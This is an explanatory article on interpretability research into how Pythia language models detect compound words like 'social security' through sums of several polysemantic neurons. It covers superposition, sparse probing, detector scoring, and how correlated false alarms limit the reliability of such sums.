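# How language models detect compound words with groups of unreliable neurons

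## Background on neurons, features and compound words

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. It receives "social security" as two tokens, which together name a system of public insurance that neither word names by itself. A two-token phrase whose meaning differs from that of its parts is called a compound word. Another example is "prime factors". To predict the next token well, the model has to detect that "security" has just followed "social".

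Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound words in Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. Each candidate neuron for "social security" also fired on many unrelated phrases, but the summed activation of three of them separated the phrase almost perfectly from other text. Explaining this result takes some vocabulary, including "polysemanticity" and "superposition", which people often use as if they meant the same thing.

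### From tokens to neurons

Tokens don't reliably match units of meaning. For example, "Harvard" is a single token when a space precedes it but splits into "Har" and "vard" when none does. A transformer, the standard design for language models, turns each token into a vector of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. The layers are of two kinds, attention layers and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers.

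An MLP layer works on each token position separately, so its output at "security" can depend on "social" only if attention has already brought that information over. An attention layer contains several heads. Each head computes a query vector at the current token, and a key vector and a value vector at that token and every earlier one. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then sums the value vectors in proportion to their weights, multiplies the sum by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at the current token. If "social" gets a high weight when the current token is "security", the residual stream at "security" then contains information about both words.

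In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied the first attention layer of GPT-2 using its weights, without running the model on any text. They split the attention score into six terms, some of which depend on position and some on the tokens themselves. The positional terms favour nearby tokens. In some heads, the term for affinity between two tokens favours plausible partners. For "Jackson", one head ranks "Peter" highest in the whole vocabulary, followed by "Jesse" and "Michael".

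The MLP layer then reads the stream. A neuron is one unit of this layer, and its activation is

aᵢ = σ(wᵢ · γ(h) + bᵢ)

where h is the residual stream at the current token, γ a normalisation step, wᵢ the neuron's input weights, bᵢ its bias and σ the nonlinearity. Pythia uses a nonlinearity called GeLU, roughly x · sigmoid(1.7x), which passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero. Each neuron also has an output vector, and the layer writes back by adding up all the output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, and adding the total (plus a constant) to the stream.

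A neuron can combine two words because of its nonlinearity. Suppose the token "security" contributes 1 to a neuron's input, the trace of "social" contributes another 1, and the bias is −1.5. "Social security" gives 0.5, so the neuron fires. "National security" gives −0.5, which becomes zero under a simple nonlinearity such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a nonlinearity, "social" would raise the neuron's output by the same amount whatever word came after it.

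Pythia's attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so the input to the layer 0 MLP contains no attention output and depends only on the current token. Neurons in that layer therefore can't detect two-token phrases, and the search for compound-word neurons has to start at layer 1.

### Detokenisation

Detokenisation is the hypothesis that early layers turn sequences of tokens into units of meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues introduced the term in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), where they reported early neurons that seemed to respond to multi-token words, including one that fires on the "ing" of "Trend|ing". They found these neurons in models with a modified nonlinearity, designed to push features onto single neurons. In ordinary models, they had made almost no progress in interpreting early MLP neurons, despite much effort. They judged neurons mainly by the passages that made them fire most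 strongly, and later added a warning that such passages show only what a neuron does when it fires strongly.

If the hypothesis is right, the model needs many units. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Only a small fraction of these are common phrases, but the smallest Pythia model has only about 12,000 neurons across all its layers. Gurnee and colleagues call the hypothesised set of units a pseudo-vocabulary and suggest it might include all common phrases.

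*From Tokens to Words* (2024) locates the assembled word in the residual stream at the word's last token. The best causal evidence on how it gets there comes from Busigin and Pinter's *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026). They took words that Llama2-7B normally receives as one token and forced a split, so that "poor" became "po" and "or". They then judged how well the model had reassembled the word by how close the stream at the last piece came, in a late layer, to the stream for the intact word. The model succeeded with "po|or" but failed with "err|or". When they copied the attention output of layer 1 (counting from zero) from successful runs into failed ones that shared the last piece, they closed on average 53% of the gap towards the successful run's word. On a measure that suits both split words and ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", the swap had an effect of 50.8% for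 split words and 6.2% for ordinary pairs.

For splits that share their first piece instead, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the MLP output closed 53%. So attention delivers a signal about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines that signal with the current piece. Both stages appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter examined.

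Their method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, though, and "social security" has none. It also treats the MLP's output as one block. When they scaled that block up and down, reassembly changed smoothly, which they take as evidence against the idea that the MLP looks up a stored entry for each word. But scaling a vector from one neuron would probably have a smooth effect too, so the test doesn't show how many neurons contribute.

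### Polysemantic neurons, distributed representations and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model may represent, such as "the current token ends the phrase social security". Researchers have not agreed on a definition, and Gurnee and colleagues settle for a property that most humans would recognise.

A polysemantic neuron fires on several unrelated features. For example, a neuron might have activation 2 on "social security", 2 on "prime factors" and 0 on everything else. Both phrases produce the same activation, so it is impossible to tell from this neuron alone which one occurred.

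In a distributed representation, a weighted combination of neurons, rather than a single neuron, represents a feature. For example, if two neurons both fire only on "social security" and later layers use their sum, the feature is distributed even though neither neuron is polysemantic.

Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be orthogonal. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced it in a very small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it kept all five, spread around the plane like the corners of a pentagon.

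Arranging five features as the corners of a pentagon causes interference, the unwanted signal that one feature produces in the read-out of another. Neighbouring corners lie 72° apart, so a feature at full strength adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the read-out of its neighbour. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes that false signal, and a feature that is active at full strength still reads 0.69. If the neighbours on both sides are active at once, they add 0.62 and the bias removes only half of it, so the arrangement depends heavily on features being rarely active.

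Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, if feature A produces activations (2, 1) in two neurons and feature B produces (1, 2), both neurons are polysemantic and both features are distributed. But there are only as many features as neurons, and simple arithmetic recovers each feature exactly: A = (2a₁ − a₂)/3 and B = (2a₂ − a₁)/3. Superposition does imply polysemanticity, as Gurnee and colleagues point out, because if a layer's neurons respond to far more features than there are neurons, the average neuron must respond to more than one. Superposition is therefore one explanation of the polysemanticity that researchers observe.

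### Why the neuron axes are special

The activations of a layer with n neurons form a point in n-dimensional space, and any set of axes can describe that point. The neurons' own axes are special because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron's value separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs (1, −1), a ReLU gives (1, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45°, the same point becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating the axes therefore changes what the layer computes. Axes that the architecture makes special in this way form a privileged basis.

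By design, the residual stream has no preferred axes. Every layer reads from it and writes to it through matrices, so rotating the whole stream and building the opposite rotation into the matrices gives the same model. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) did this to a model with 200 million parameters, after replacing its normalisation step with one that treats all axes alike. The effect on the model's prediction error was tiny, far smaller than the difference between training runs from different random starting points.

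Training can make some coordinates of the residual stream behave differently from others, even though the architecture treats the choice of axes as arbitrary. In a typical layer of an ordinary version of the same model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values on some token. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales its updates separately for each coordinate. Later work is consistent with that explanation. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains that if the parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward, plain gradient descent arrives at the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam arrives at a different one. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports a test in which the rotation changed the matrix that Adam found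 by about a third of its size, while the gradient descent result changed by no more than rounding error.

A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it. Neurons are still a sensible place to look for features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a model's features as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that researchers train to re-express activations along a larger set of directions.

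### Scoring a detector

We need a cut-off and a score to say that a neuron "detects" a phrase. The table shows ten invented tokens and one invented neuron, which we count as detecting "social security" when its activation is above a cut-off of 1.0.

| Previous token | Current token | Activation | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| social | security | 2.1 | yes | true positive |
| national | security | 0.2 | no | true negative |
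| social | security | 1.6 | yes | true positive |
| prime | factors | 2.4 | yes | false positive |
| social | media | 0.1 | no | true negative |
| social | security | 0.7 | no | false negative |
| machine | learning | 1.3 | yes | false positive |
| social | security | 1.9 | yes | true positive |
| the | house | 0.0 | no | true negative |
| Peter | Jackson | 1.8 | yes | false positive |

Precision is the share of "yes" answers that are right: 3 of 6, or 0.50. Recall is the share of real occurrences that get a "yes": 3 of 4, or 0.75. F1 combines the two and is low whenever either of them is low:

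F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60

None of these figures includes true negatives, which is useful for rare phrases. A detector that always output "no" would be right on almost every token of ordinary text but would have zero recall.

Moving the cut-off helps only a little. At 0.5 the neuron detects all four occurrences but still has three false positives, for an F1 of 0.73. No other cut-off does better, because "prime factors" activates the neuron more than any occurrence of "social security" does. The choice of test tokens makes a much larger difference. Without "prime factors", "machine learning" and "Peter Jackson" in the table, the neuron would score a perfect 1.0 at the same cut-off and would look like a dedicated "social security" neuron.

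A cut-off also works on the sum of several neurons' activations, and the same measures can then be used to score the whole group. But each neuron in the group may be as unreliable as the one in the table, with its own false positives. What does it mean, then, for a group to detect a phrase that none of its neurons detects reliably?

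## The experiment that found groups of neurons for "social security"

Gurnee and colleagues believed their "social security" neurons were the first example of neuron superposition in a real language model. Earlier demonstrations came from toy networks. They published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023. Co-author Neel Nanda later said in an interview with The Inside View, *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, that it was "kind of embarrassing" for the field that nobody had produced such a case study before.

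The researchers first searched for neurons with a classification test on short texts chosen for the purpose, then observed the same neurons on a large body of ordinary text. On the ordinary text, the sum of three neurons succeeded in detecting "social security" where the single neurons had failed.

### The phrases and their near misses

To choose the phrases, Gurnee and colleagues started from the thousand most common word pairs in the test portion of the Pile, the text collection on which EleutherAI trained Pythia. They dropped any pair in which one word predicted the other with probability 0.3 or more. "Los Angeles" would probably fail this check, because "Angeles" follows "Los" so often. From the remaining pairs, they hand-picked those that mean something quite different from the two separate words.

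This left 21 compound words. Seven belong to medicine and biology (blood pressure, side effects, clinical trials, gene expression, cell lines, public health and mental health) and four to mathematics and experimental science (prime factors, second derivative, control group and magnetic field). Five concern law and government (social security, federal government, human rights, third party and trial court), and the other five are everyday terms (living room, high school, social media, credit card and North America). The hand-picking was fairly loose. "Side effects" fits the description well, but "federal government" means more or less what its words suggest.

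For each pair XY, they collected three groups of texts, each 24 tokens long:

- 2,000 texts that end in XY, such as "social security"
- 4,000 texts that end in X and some other word, such as "social media"
- 4,000 texts that end in some other word and Y, such as "national security"

For 21 pairs, this would make 210,000 texts. The reported total is 167,959, so some pairs presumably had fewer examples, but a fifth of the texts are still positives. The classifier uses only the neuron activations at the last token of each text.

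The near misses make the test much harder than a comparison with random text. A neuron that fires on every "security" would look like an excellent detector of "social security" if it were tested against random tokens. Here it fires on all 2,000 positives but also on the 4,000 texts that end in a different word followed by "security", so its precision is 1/3, its recall is 1 and its F1 is only 0.50. A neuron that fires whenever the previous token is "social" gets the same score. A neuron has to combine the two words to do much better.

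Every text in the "social security" test ends in a word pair that contains "social", "security" or both, so the test never includes unrelated phrases such as "prime factors". A neuron could fire on many such phrases without lowering its score.

### How a sparse probe selects neurons

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. An ordinary linear probe can use every neuron in a layer, which makes it almost useless for testing whether the model itself detects "social security". Nanda explained why in his interview with The Inside View. Models readily store the current token and the previous one. Suppose a probe adds 1 if the current token is "security" and 1 if the previous token is "social". "Social security" then scores 2 and pairs with only one matching word score 1, so a cut-off of 1.5 separates them. The probe can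 therefore detect the phrase even if the model never combines the two words.

A sparse probe may use at most k neurons, where k can be as low as 1. This makes it harder for the probe to assemble the phrase from scattered traces of the two words. Gurnee and colleagues trained their sparse probes in five steps:

1. Run the model on every text and record the activation of each neuron in one layer at the last token.
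2. Score each neuron j by the difference between its average activation on positives and its average on negatives, sⱼ = mean(aⱼ | XY) − mean(aⱼ | near misses). Keep the 1,024 neurons with the highest scores.
3. Select k of these neurons.
4. Fit a new classifier that uses only the k selected neurons.
5. Measure its F1 on texts that played no part in the training.

They repeated this for each layer of each model. The classifier in step 4 is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability:

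p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁a₁ + … + βₖaₖ))

It outputs "yes" when p is above 0.5. The two classes had equal total weight during training, so an error on one of the 2,000 positives counted four times as much as an error on one of the 8,000 negatives.

Selecting the neurons in step 3 is the difficult part because there are so many possible groups. One layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons, which can form about 92 billion groups of three, and even 1,024 neurons can form about 178 million. The fastest shortcut is to take the k neurons with the highest scores from step 2. This can miss better groups when the top neurons are near copies of one another, since a lower-scoring neuron that adds different information would help more. Optimal sparse probing instead searches for the best group as a whole and, if it finishes, proves that no other group does better on its training objective. It is so slow that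 the researchers limited each search to the top 50 neurons and one minute, and it often ran out of time.

The table gives the average F1 and running time for six selection methods. The averages cover all 100+ features in the study, from programming languages to parts of speech, so they are not scores for compound words.

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
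| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of class means | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic (difference relative to spread) | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest weights in a regularised full probe | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

Apart from random selection, the methods score within about two percentage points of one another, so the choice among them probably matters little. But a probe on one randomly chosen neuron scores 0.573 on average, and a probe on eight reaches 0.755. Neurons contain much incidental information about almost any feature, so a respectable probe score doesn't show that a neuron has any particular connection to that feature.

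For larger groups, Gurnee and colleagues used a method they call adaptive thresholding. They trained a probe on many neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, retrained on the rest and repeated this until only one neuron was left. This gave them a score for every group size along the way.

### Single neurons on ordinary text

The search started at layer 1 because the layer 0 neurons in Pythia receive no information about earlier tokens. For each of the 21 compound words, Gurnee and colleagues found many individual neurons that separated the phrase from its near misses almost perfectly. In the early layers of Pythia 1B, one to five neurons usually stood out, but even the fiftieth-best neuron in a layer had a high F1.

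The researchers then recorded the neurons' activations on a much wider range of text and found that the neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. Without this test, the earlier results would have suggested that the model has more than enough neurons dedicated to compound words.

Their main example is neuron 111 in layer 1 of the 70-million-parameter model (70M.L1.N111). It fires on "factors" in "prime factors" and on "International Coven", which is presumably the start of "International Covenant" after the tokeniser has split the second word. They plotted many more such phrases and said that even these only scratched the surface.

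Researchers usually find out what a neuron does by collecting the passages that activate it most strongly. For N111, this method is very misleading. Gurnee and colleagues made their plot from 300 million tokens of the Pile's test text. They also looked at 10 billion tokens of training text, where 16 of the 20 strongest activations came from the token "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe", such as "Schönheit" (beauty). Someone who read only those 20 passages would probably label N111 a detector of a German word fragment and never learn that it fires on "prime factors".

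They also plotted neuron 0 in layer 1 of all seven models and showed the same kind of mixture. They presumably chose neuron 0 arbitrarily, so it is better evidence than N111, which could be an odd neuron that they picked because it was striking.

A small calculation shows how a neuron can do so well on the near misses and so badly on ordinary text. Suppose that one token in 100,000 completes the phrase "social security". A neuron fires on all of these, never fires on a near miss, and fires on one in every thousand other tokens. In a million tokens it is right 10 times and wrong about 1,000 times, so its precision is about 1%. In the classification test the same neuron would score a perfect 1.0. (These rates are invented.)

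Gurnee and colleagues note in a footnote that all of the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, which they call consistent with superposition. This is weak evidence for superposition, because they computed precision and recall on the probing texts, which contain few unrelated phrases, and their training procedure favours recall anyway. Suppose a probe makes errors on 5% of the positives and 5% of the near misses. It accepts 1,900 of 2,000 positives, for a recall of 0.95, and 400 of 8,000 near misses, for a precision of 1,900/2,300, or 0.83. A slightly noisy neuron that responded only to "social security" could produce the same pattern. The activations on ordinary text are much better evidence that these neurons are polysemantic.

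### The sum of three neurons

For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues took three neurons from the same layer and drew histograms of their activations. They sorted the tokens into four groups: "security" after "social", other tokens after "social", "security" after other words, and everything else.

In all three neurons, the activations for "social security" lie well above those for the two kinds of near miss, as expected from the classification test. But the "everything else" group has a long tail that extends even higher, so unrelated phrases can produce a neuron's strongest activations. Raising the cut-off would therefore exclude "social security" before it excluded the worst false positives.

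They then added the three neurons' activations at each token. The totals for "social security" lay almost entirely above those for every other combination of tokens they observed, which they describe as "nearly perfect separation". This works because all three neurons fire on "social security", but the unrelated phrases they fire on mostly differ from neuron to neuron.

The sum's simplicity is a strength. Each neuron counts equally, so there were no weights to fit, and with only three neurons a classifier has little scope to build the phrase out of unrelated features. The comparison also includes everything else in the sampled text. This matters because the near-miss test leaves out the relevant false positives, so it can't show whether a group benefits from its neurons having different ones. The researchers don't describe how they chose the three neurons. If they used a probe trained on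 near misses, the neurons' success on ordinary text would be impressive generalisation. If they chose the neurons after looking at the histograms, the result would show that such a group exists, which is still interesting but easier to achieve.

They also report no cut-off, precision, recall or F1 for the sum, and support "nearly perfect separation" only with a histogram. Error rates matter a lot for a rare phrase. If one token in 100,000 completes "social security" and the sum wrongly exceeds the cut-off on one other token in 100,000, then a million tokens contain 10 correct detections and about 10 false ones. Half of the detections would be wrong, but ten false detections in a million tokens would be very hard to see in a histogram.

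Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem with another neuron in the same study. It seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 above 0.95, but when they counted its activations, fewer than half were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score. The same count for the "social security" sum would have been much more useful than another histogram.

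They trained their probes on values after the GeLU, because the layer's output depends linearly on these values and later layers can therefore use sums of them. Their histograms of individual neurons often show values from before the GeLU instead, to avoid a large spike near zero. Anyone who repeats the experiment should add the values after the GeLU. Before it, each neuron's value is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, so the sum of three neurons' values is too. That sum could separate "social security" from near misses in the same trivial way as the probe that adds "previous token is social" to "current token is security".

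Nanda told The Inside View that the paper should probably have included a control experiment, which would have helped to rule out such trivial explanations. The experiment compares familiar pairs such as "social security" with random pairs such as "social lap". A probe with access to every neuron should detect both easily, since it only needs information about the two tokens. But if the model builds detectors for phrases it has learned, a probe with only a few neurons should do much better on the familiar pairs. If a probe with three neurons did equally well on "social lap", that would be evidence only of the model's general memory for recent tokens.

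The probes and the sum don't show that the model uses these neurons to recognise the phrase. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a probe can predict a property that the model's computation doesn't use. A direct test would be to delete the three neurons and check whether the model's predictions after "social security" get worse. Gurnee and colleagues ran this kind of test on neurons that respond to a whole language or type of document, but they report none for compound words. In the interview, Nanda said he didn't know how many neurons one would have to delete to erase a model's memory of "social security".

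Finding three neurons that together detect one phrase also can't establish superposition, which requires more features than dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues argue for superposition from the enormous number of phrases and names that models handle, and from the sizes of the neurons' weights and biases. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that they did not try to demonstrate it by counting features.

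### The other compound words and larger models

"Social security" is the best-documented case, but Gurnee and colleagues made similar plots for all 21 compound words, using neurons from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B. They give no error rates for individual phrases, including "social security", so it is hard to say how much the method's accuracy varies between them.

Three neurons were enough to produce a clear plot, but that doesn't show that the model uses exactly three. To estimate the real number, the researchers trained probes with more and more neurons and measured the logistic loss, which penalises a classifier for being unsure as well as for being wrong. The loss fell as a power law in the number of neurons, then stopped falling. The researchers cautiously suggest that the point where it stopped may indicate how many neurons the model uses.

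They reason that a later layer benefits from a wide gap between activations on the true phrase and on everything else. If the weakest "social security" activation is only just above the strongest false one, a cut-off separates them, but the signal is still noisy. More neurons would widen the gap, so the model may well use more than it needs to classify correctly. But the loss comes from the near-miss texts, so the kink is at best a rough guide to what the model needs on ordinary text.

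EleutherAI trained the seven Pythia models on the same text in the same order, so they can be compared across sizes. The largest has eight times as many neurons per layer as the smallest, and about 43 times as many in total.

| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 2,048 | 12,288 |
| Pythia 160M | 12 | 3,072 | 36,864 |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 4,096 | 98,304 |
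| Pythia 1B | 16 | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 24 | 8,192 | 196,608 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 32 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 16,384 | 524,288 |

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model with half a million neurons represents common phrases with fewer neurons each than smaller models do, perhaps even one per phrase. They reduced k from 256 to 1 in every model, took the F1 of the best layer at each step and averaged it over the compound words. They were surprised by how little the results changed with model size. For programming languages and facts about people, however, a few neurons were enough for detection only in the larger models.

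They explain this with the quantisation hypothesis, that models learn features roughly in order of how much each improves prediction. Common compound words come early in that order, so even the smallest model has learned them, and the larger models represent them in much the same way. Larger models would use their extra capacity for rarer features.

That may be right, but this test was unlikely to show anything else. Single neurons already separate the phrases from their near misses almost perfectly, which leaves little room for a larger model to improve. More importantly, a neuron that fires only on "social security" can get the same score as one that also fires on a thousand other phrases. The scores might therefore look the same even if Pythia 6.9B had dedicated neurons for all 21 phrases and Pythia 70M had none. The test shows that a few neurons can tell these phrases from near misses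 equally well at every model size. Finding out whether individual neurons become less polysemantic in larger models would require the ordinary-text comparison at each size.

### Later work

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the three-neuron sum on a model from 2025 or 2026. Gurnee and colleagues used the first release of Pythia, which EleutherAI has since updated, so neuron 111 in a newer version may not respond to the same phrases.

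The closest follow-up is *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), which uses the same kind of near misses on a much larger scale. Transcoders are separate networks trained to imitate an MLP layer using a larger set of units, few of which are active at once. The paper's tests cover 1,500 word pairs from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, including "social security" and "prime factors". Each pair has 1,600 positive texts and 800 of each kind of near miss, so half of the texts are positives instead of a fifth.

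The pairs are also selected differently. Gurnee and colleagues picked phrases by hand for their change in meaning, while *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* ranks pairs by pointwise mutual information, log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))], which is high when two words occur together far more often than chance would predict. This ranking removes the subjective step and makes 1,500 pairs practical, but it also admits pairs that often occur together without changing meaning.

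One of its two measures is the usual classification score on held-out texts. The other counts how many of the ten passages of ordinary web text that activate the selected unit most strongly contain the phrase. N111 would have scored poorly on this second measure. Since 16 of its top 20 passages were German, at least six of its top ten were too, so no English phrase could have scored above 4 out of 10. But the measure applies to one unit at a time, so a neuron that is useful only in a group of three would fail it. The measure therefore can't confirm or refute the finding about sums.

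Busigin and Pinter's split-word experiments help check which layers to search for compound-word neurons, though they don't identify individual neurons. In models with rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, most of the reassembly of a split word happened within the first one to five layers. The compound-word neurons that Gurnee's group plotted fall within this range, in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia, which uses rotary encoding. In models that learn a separate vector for each position, reassembly took five to ten layers, so a search for similar groups of neurons there would need to go deeper.

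## Why a sum of unreliable neurons can be reliable

The three neurons that Gurnee and colleagues added together all fired on "social security", but the other phrases they fired on were mostly different for each neuron. When "prime factors" activates one neuron and leaves the other two near zero, the sum is well below the sum for a phrase that activates all three. The sum's reliability depends mainly on how often the neurons fire on the same wrong phrases.

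### A rare phrase and a 1% false-alarm rate

Suppose that one token in 100,000 completes the phrase "social security". Each neuron always fires on the phrase and also fires on 1% of all other tokens. (These rates are invented.)

A 1% false-alarm rate is far too high for detecting a phrase that occurs only 100 times in ten million tokens. A single neuron fires on all 100 occurrences and on about 100,000 other tokens, so only about 0.1% of its activations are correct.

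If the neurons' false alarms are unrelated, a second neuron fires on 1% of the first one's 100,000 false alarms. Counting only the tokens on which both fire therefore leaves 1,000 false alarms, and requiring a third neuron to fire as well leaves 10.

| Neurons that must all fire | Correct detections | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
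| 3 | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 4 | 100 | 0.1 | 99.9% |

In general, if the phrase has frequency p and each of k independent neurons has a false-alarm rate of f,

precision = p / (p + (1 − p) · fᵏ)

Each neuron improves the odds by a factor of 1/f, which is 100 here. The odds start at 1 to 100,000 and become 1 to 1,000 with one neuron, 1 to 10 with two, and 10 to 1 with three.

This result depends on the neurons' false alarms being independent. Suppose instead that whenever one neuron gives a false alarm, the next has a 10% chance of giving one too. Two neurons then leave 10,000 false alarms and three leave 1,000, so the precision of three neurons drops from 91% to 9%.

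### Adding activations instead of requiring agreement

An MLP layer adds up its neurons' outputs, and later layers use the total. The layer doesn't require all three neurons to fire, though such a rule is easy to analyse.

Suppose three neurons each have an activation of about 2 on "social security", so their sum is about 6, and the cut-off is 5. An unrelated phrase that activates one neuron to the usual level gives a sum of 2, and one that activates two gives 4, so both fall below the cut-off. But an unrelated phrase that activates a single neuron to 5.5 passes the cut-off even if the other two don't respond.

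If one neuron activates too strongly on an unrelated phrase, the other two can't cancel the error. A GeLU's output never falls below about −0.17, so a neuron that doesn't fire contributes roughly zero, however negative its input. This matters because the neurons in the experiment activated most strongly on unrelated phrases. The sum still separated "social security" from other text almost perfectly, so activations strong enough to pass the cut-off alone were presumably rare in the sampled text.

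One neuron is less able to pass the cut-off alone in a larger group. With thirty neurons, the total on the phrase is 60. If the cut-off rises in proportion, to 50, a single neuron would need an activation 25 times its usual level to pass it, compared with 2.5 times in the group of three.

A sum also tolerates a weak response. If one neuron reaches only 1.2 on an unusual occurrence of "social security", the total is 5.2, which is still above the threshold. A rule that required every neuron to exceed 1.5 would miss this occurrence. If each of the three neurons independently misses 10% of occurrences, a rule that requires all three to fire detects only 0.9³, or about 73%, of them.

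### How separation grows with the number of neurons

Real activations vary in strength, so a more general calculation has to use averages and spreads. A detector's separation, d′, is the difference between its average values on the phrase and on other tokens, divided by the standard deviation σ of its values. For simplicity, we assume that σ is the same for the phrase and for other tokens.

Take k equally good neurons, each with an average difference of Δ, so that d′ = Δ/σ. In their sum, the differences add up to kΔ. The variance of the sum is kσ² from the individual neurons, plus rσ² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of neurons, where r is the correlation between two neurons' fluctuations. The standard deviation of the sum is therefore σ√(k(1 + (k − 1)r)). Dividing kΔ by this gives

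d′ₖ = d′ · √( k / (1 + (k − 1)r) )

With r = 0 the separation grows as √k, because the signal grows in proportion to k while the independent fluctuations partly cancel.

The table gives the corresponding error rates for neurons with d′ = 1.5. These rates hold if the values are normally distributed and the cut-off is halfway between the two averages, so the rate of false alarms equals the rate of misses.

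| Neurons | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 3 | 9.7% | 12% | 15% |
| 9 | 1.2% | 4.7% | 11% |
| 30 | 0.002% | 1.9% | 9.4% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 1.2% | 8.8% |
| No limit | 0 | 0.9% | 8.5% |

Even a small correlation between neurons greatly reduces the benefit of summing them. At r = 0.1, a hundred neurons do about as well as nine independent ones. As k grows, the factor under the square root approaches 1/r, so adding neurons can never make the sum more reliable than a sum of 1/r independent ones. This limit is ten independent neurons at r = 0.1 and about three at r = 0.3.

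An error rate of 1.2% is far too high for a phrase that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, so the cut-off has to be higher. To detect 98% of occurrences with only one false alarm per million other tokens, the sum needs a separation of about 6.8, which takes 21 independent neurons with d′ = 1.5. If the neurons are correlated at r = 0.1, the separation cannot exceed 4.7, so even an unlimited number of them would miss about half of the occurrences at the same false-alarm rate.

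The formula for d′ₖ doesn't require normally distributed values, but these error rates do. If the neurons' values on unrelated phrases have long tails, a high cut-off would probably give more false alarms than the normal curve predicts.

### What could make neurons err together

Neuroscientists have studied the same limit in brains. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* describes how a single neuron often detected a weak stimulus as well as the animal's whole visual system did, although pooling many neurons should have done better. Correlated noise could explain this, because it eventually ends the steady improvement in detection that adding neurons would otherwise bring.

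Correlations between neurons in brains can be large enough to limit how reliable their sum is. Farbodkia, Shen and colleagues (2014), in *How noise correlations impact the amount of information in superior colliculus*, recorded pairs of neurons in monkeys during a visual search task. Pairs that responded to the same region of the visual field had an average noise correlation of 0.14. If the formula above holds for an equal-weight sum of such neurons, the sum can never be more reliable than a sum of about seven independent neurons, however many neurons it includes.

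That number can't be applied to language models. In a brain, the noise is variation between repeated presentations of the same stimulus. A language model computes the same activations every time it processes the same text, so it has no noise of this kind. In the formula, its "noise" is the variation in activation between tokens, and r measures how much two neurons tend to activate on the same unrelated tokens. Gurnee and colleagues don't give a value for r.

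There are several plausible reasons why neurons in a "social security" group might share false alarms:

- Each of them has to respond to the token "security", so "national security" brings all of them closer to firing.
- They may depend on the same attention head for information about the previous word. In "social and national security", a head that puts some weight on "social" two words too far back would mislead every neuron that relies on it.
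- They may also respond to the general subject. If several of them fire a little more readily in any text about government benefits, their totals will rise together there.

The false alarms on unrelated phrases such as "prime factors" are more likely to be independent, because nothing about detecting "social security" makes two neurons fire on the same unrelated phrases.

The ceiling of 1/r applies to sums with equal weights, and unequal weights can sometimes avoid it. If neurons A and B both fire on "social security" and "national security", while neuron C fires only on "national security", then A + B is the same for both phrases, but A + B − 2C is 2 for the first and 0 for the second. C improves the detector for "social security" without ever firing on that phrase, because it fires on the phrase where A and B are both wrong.

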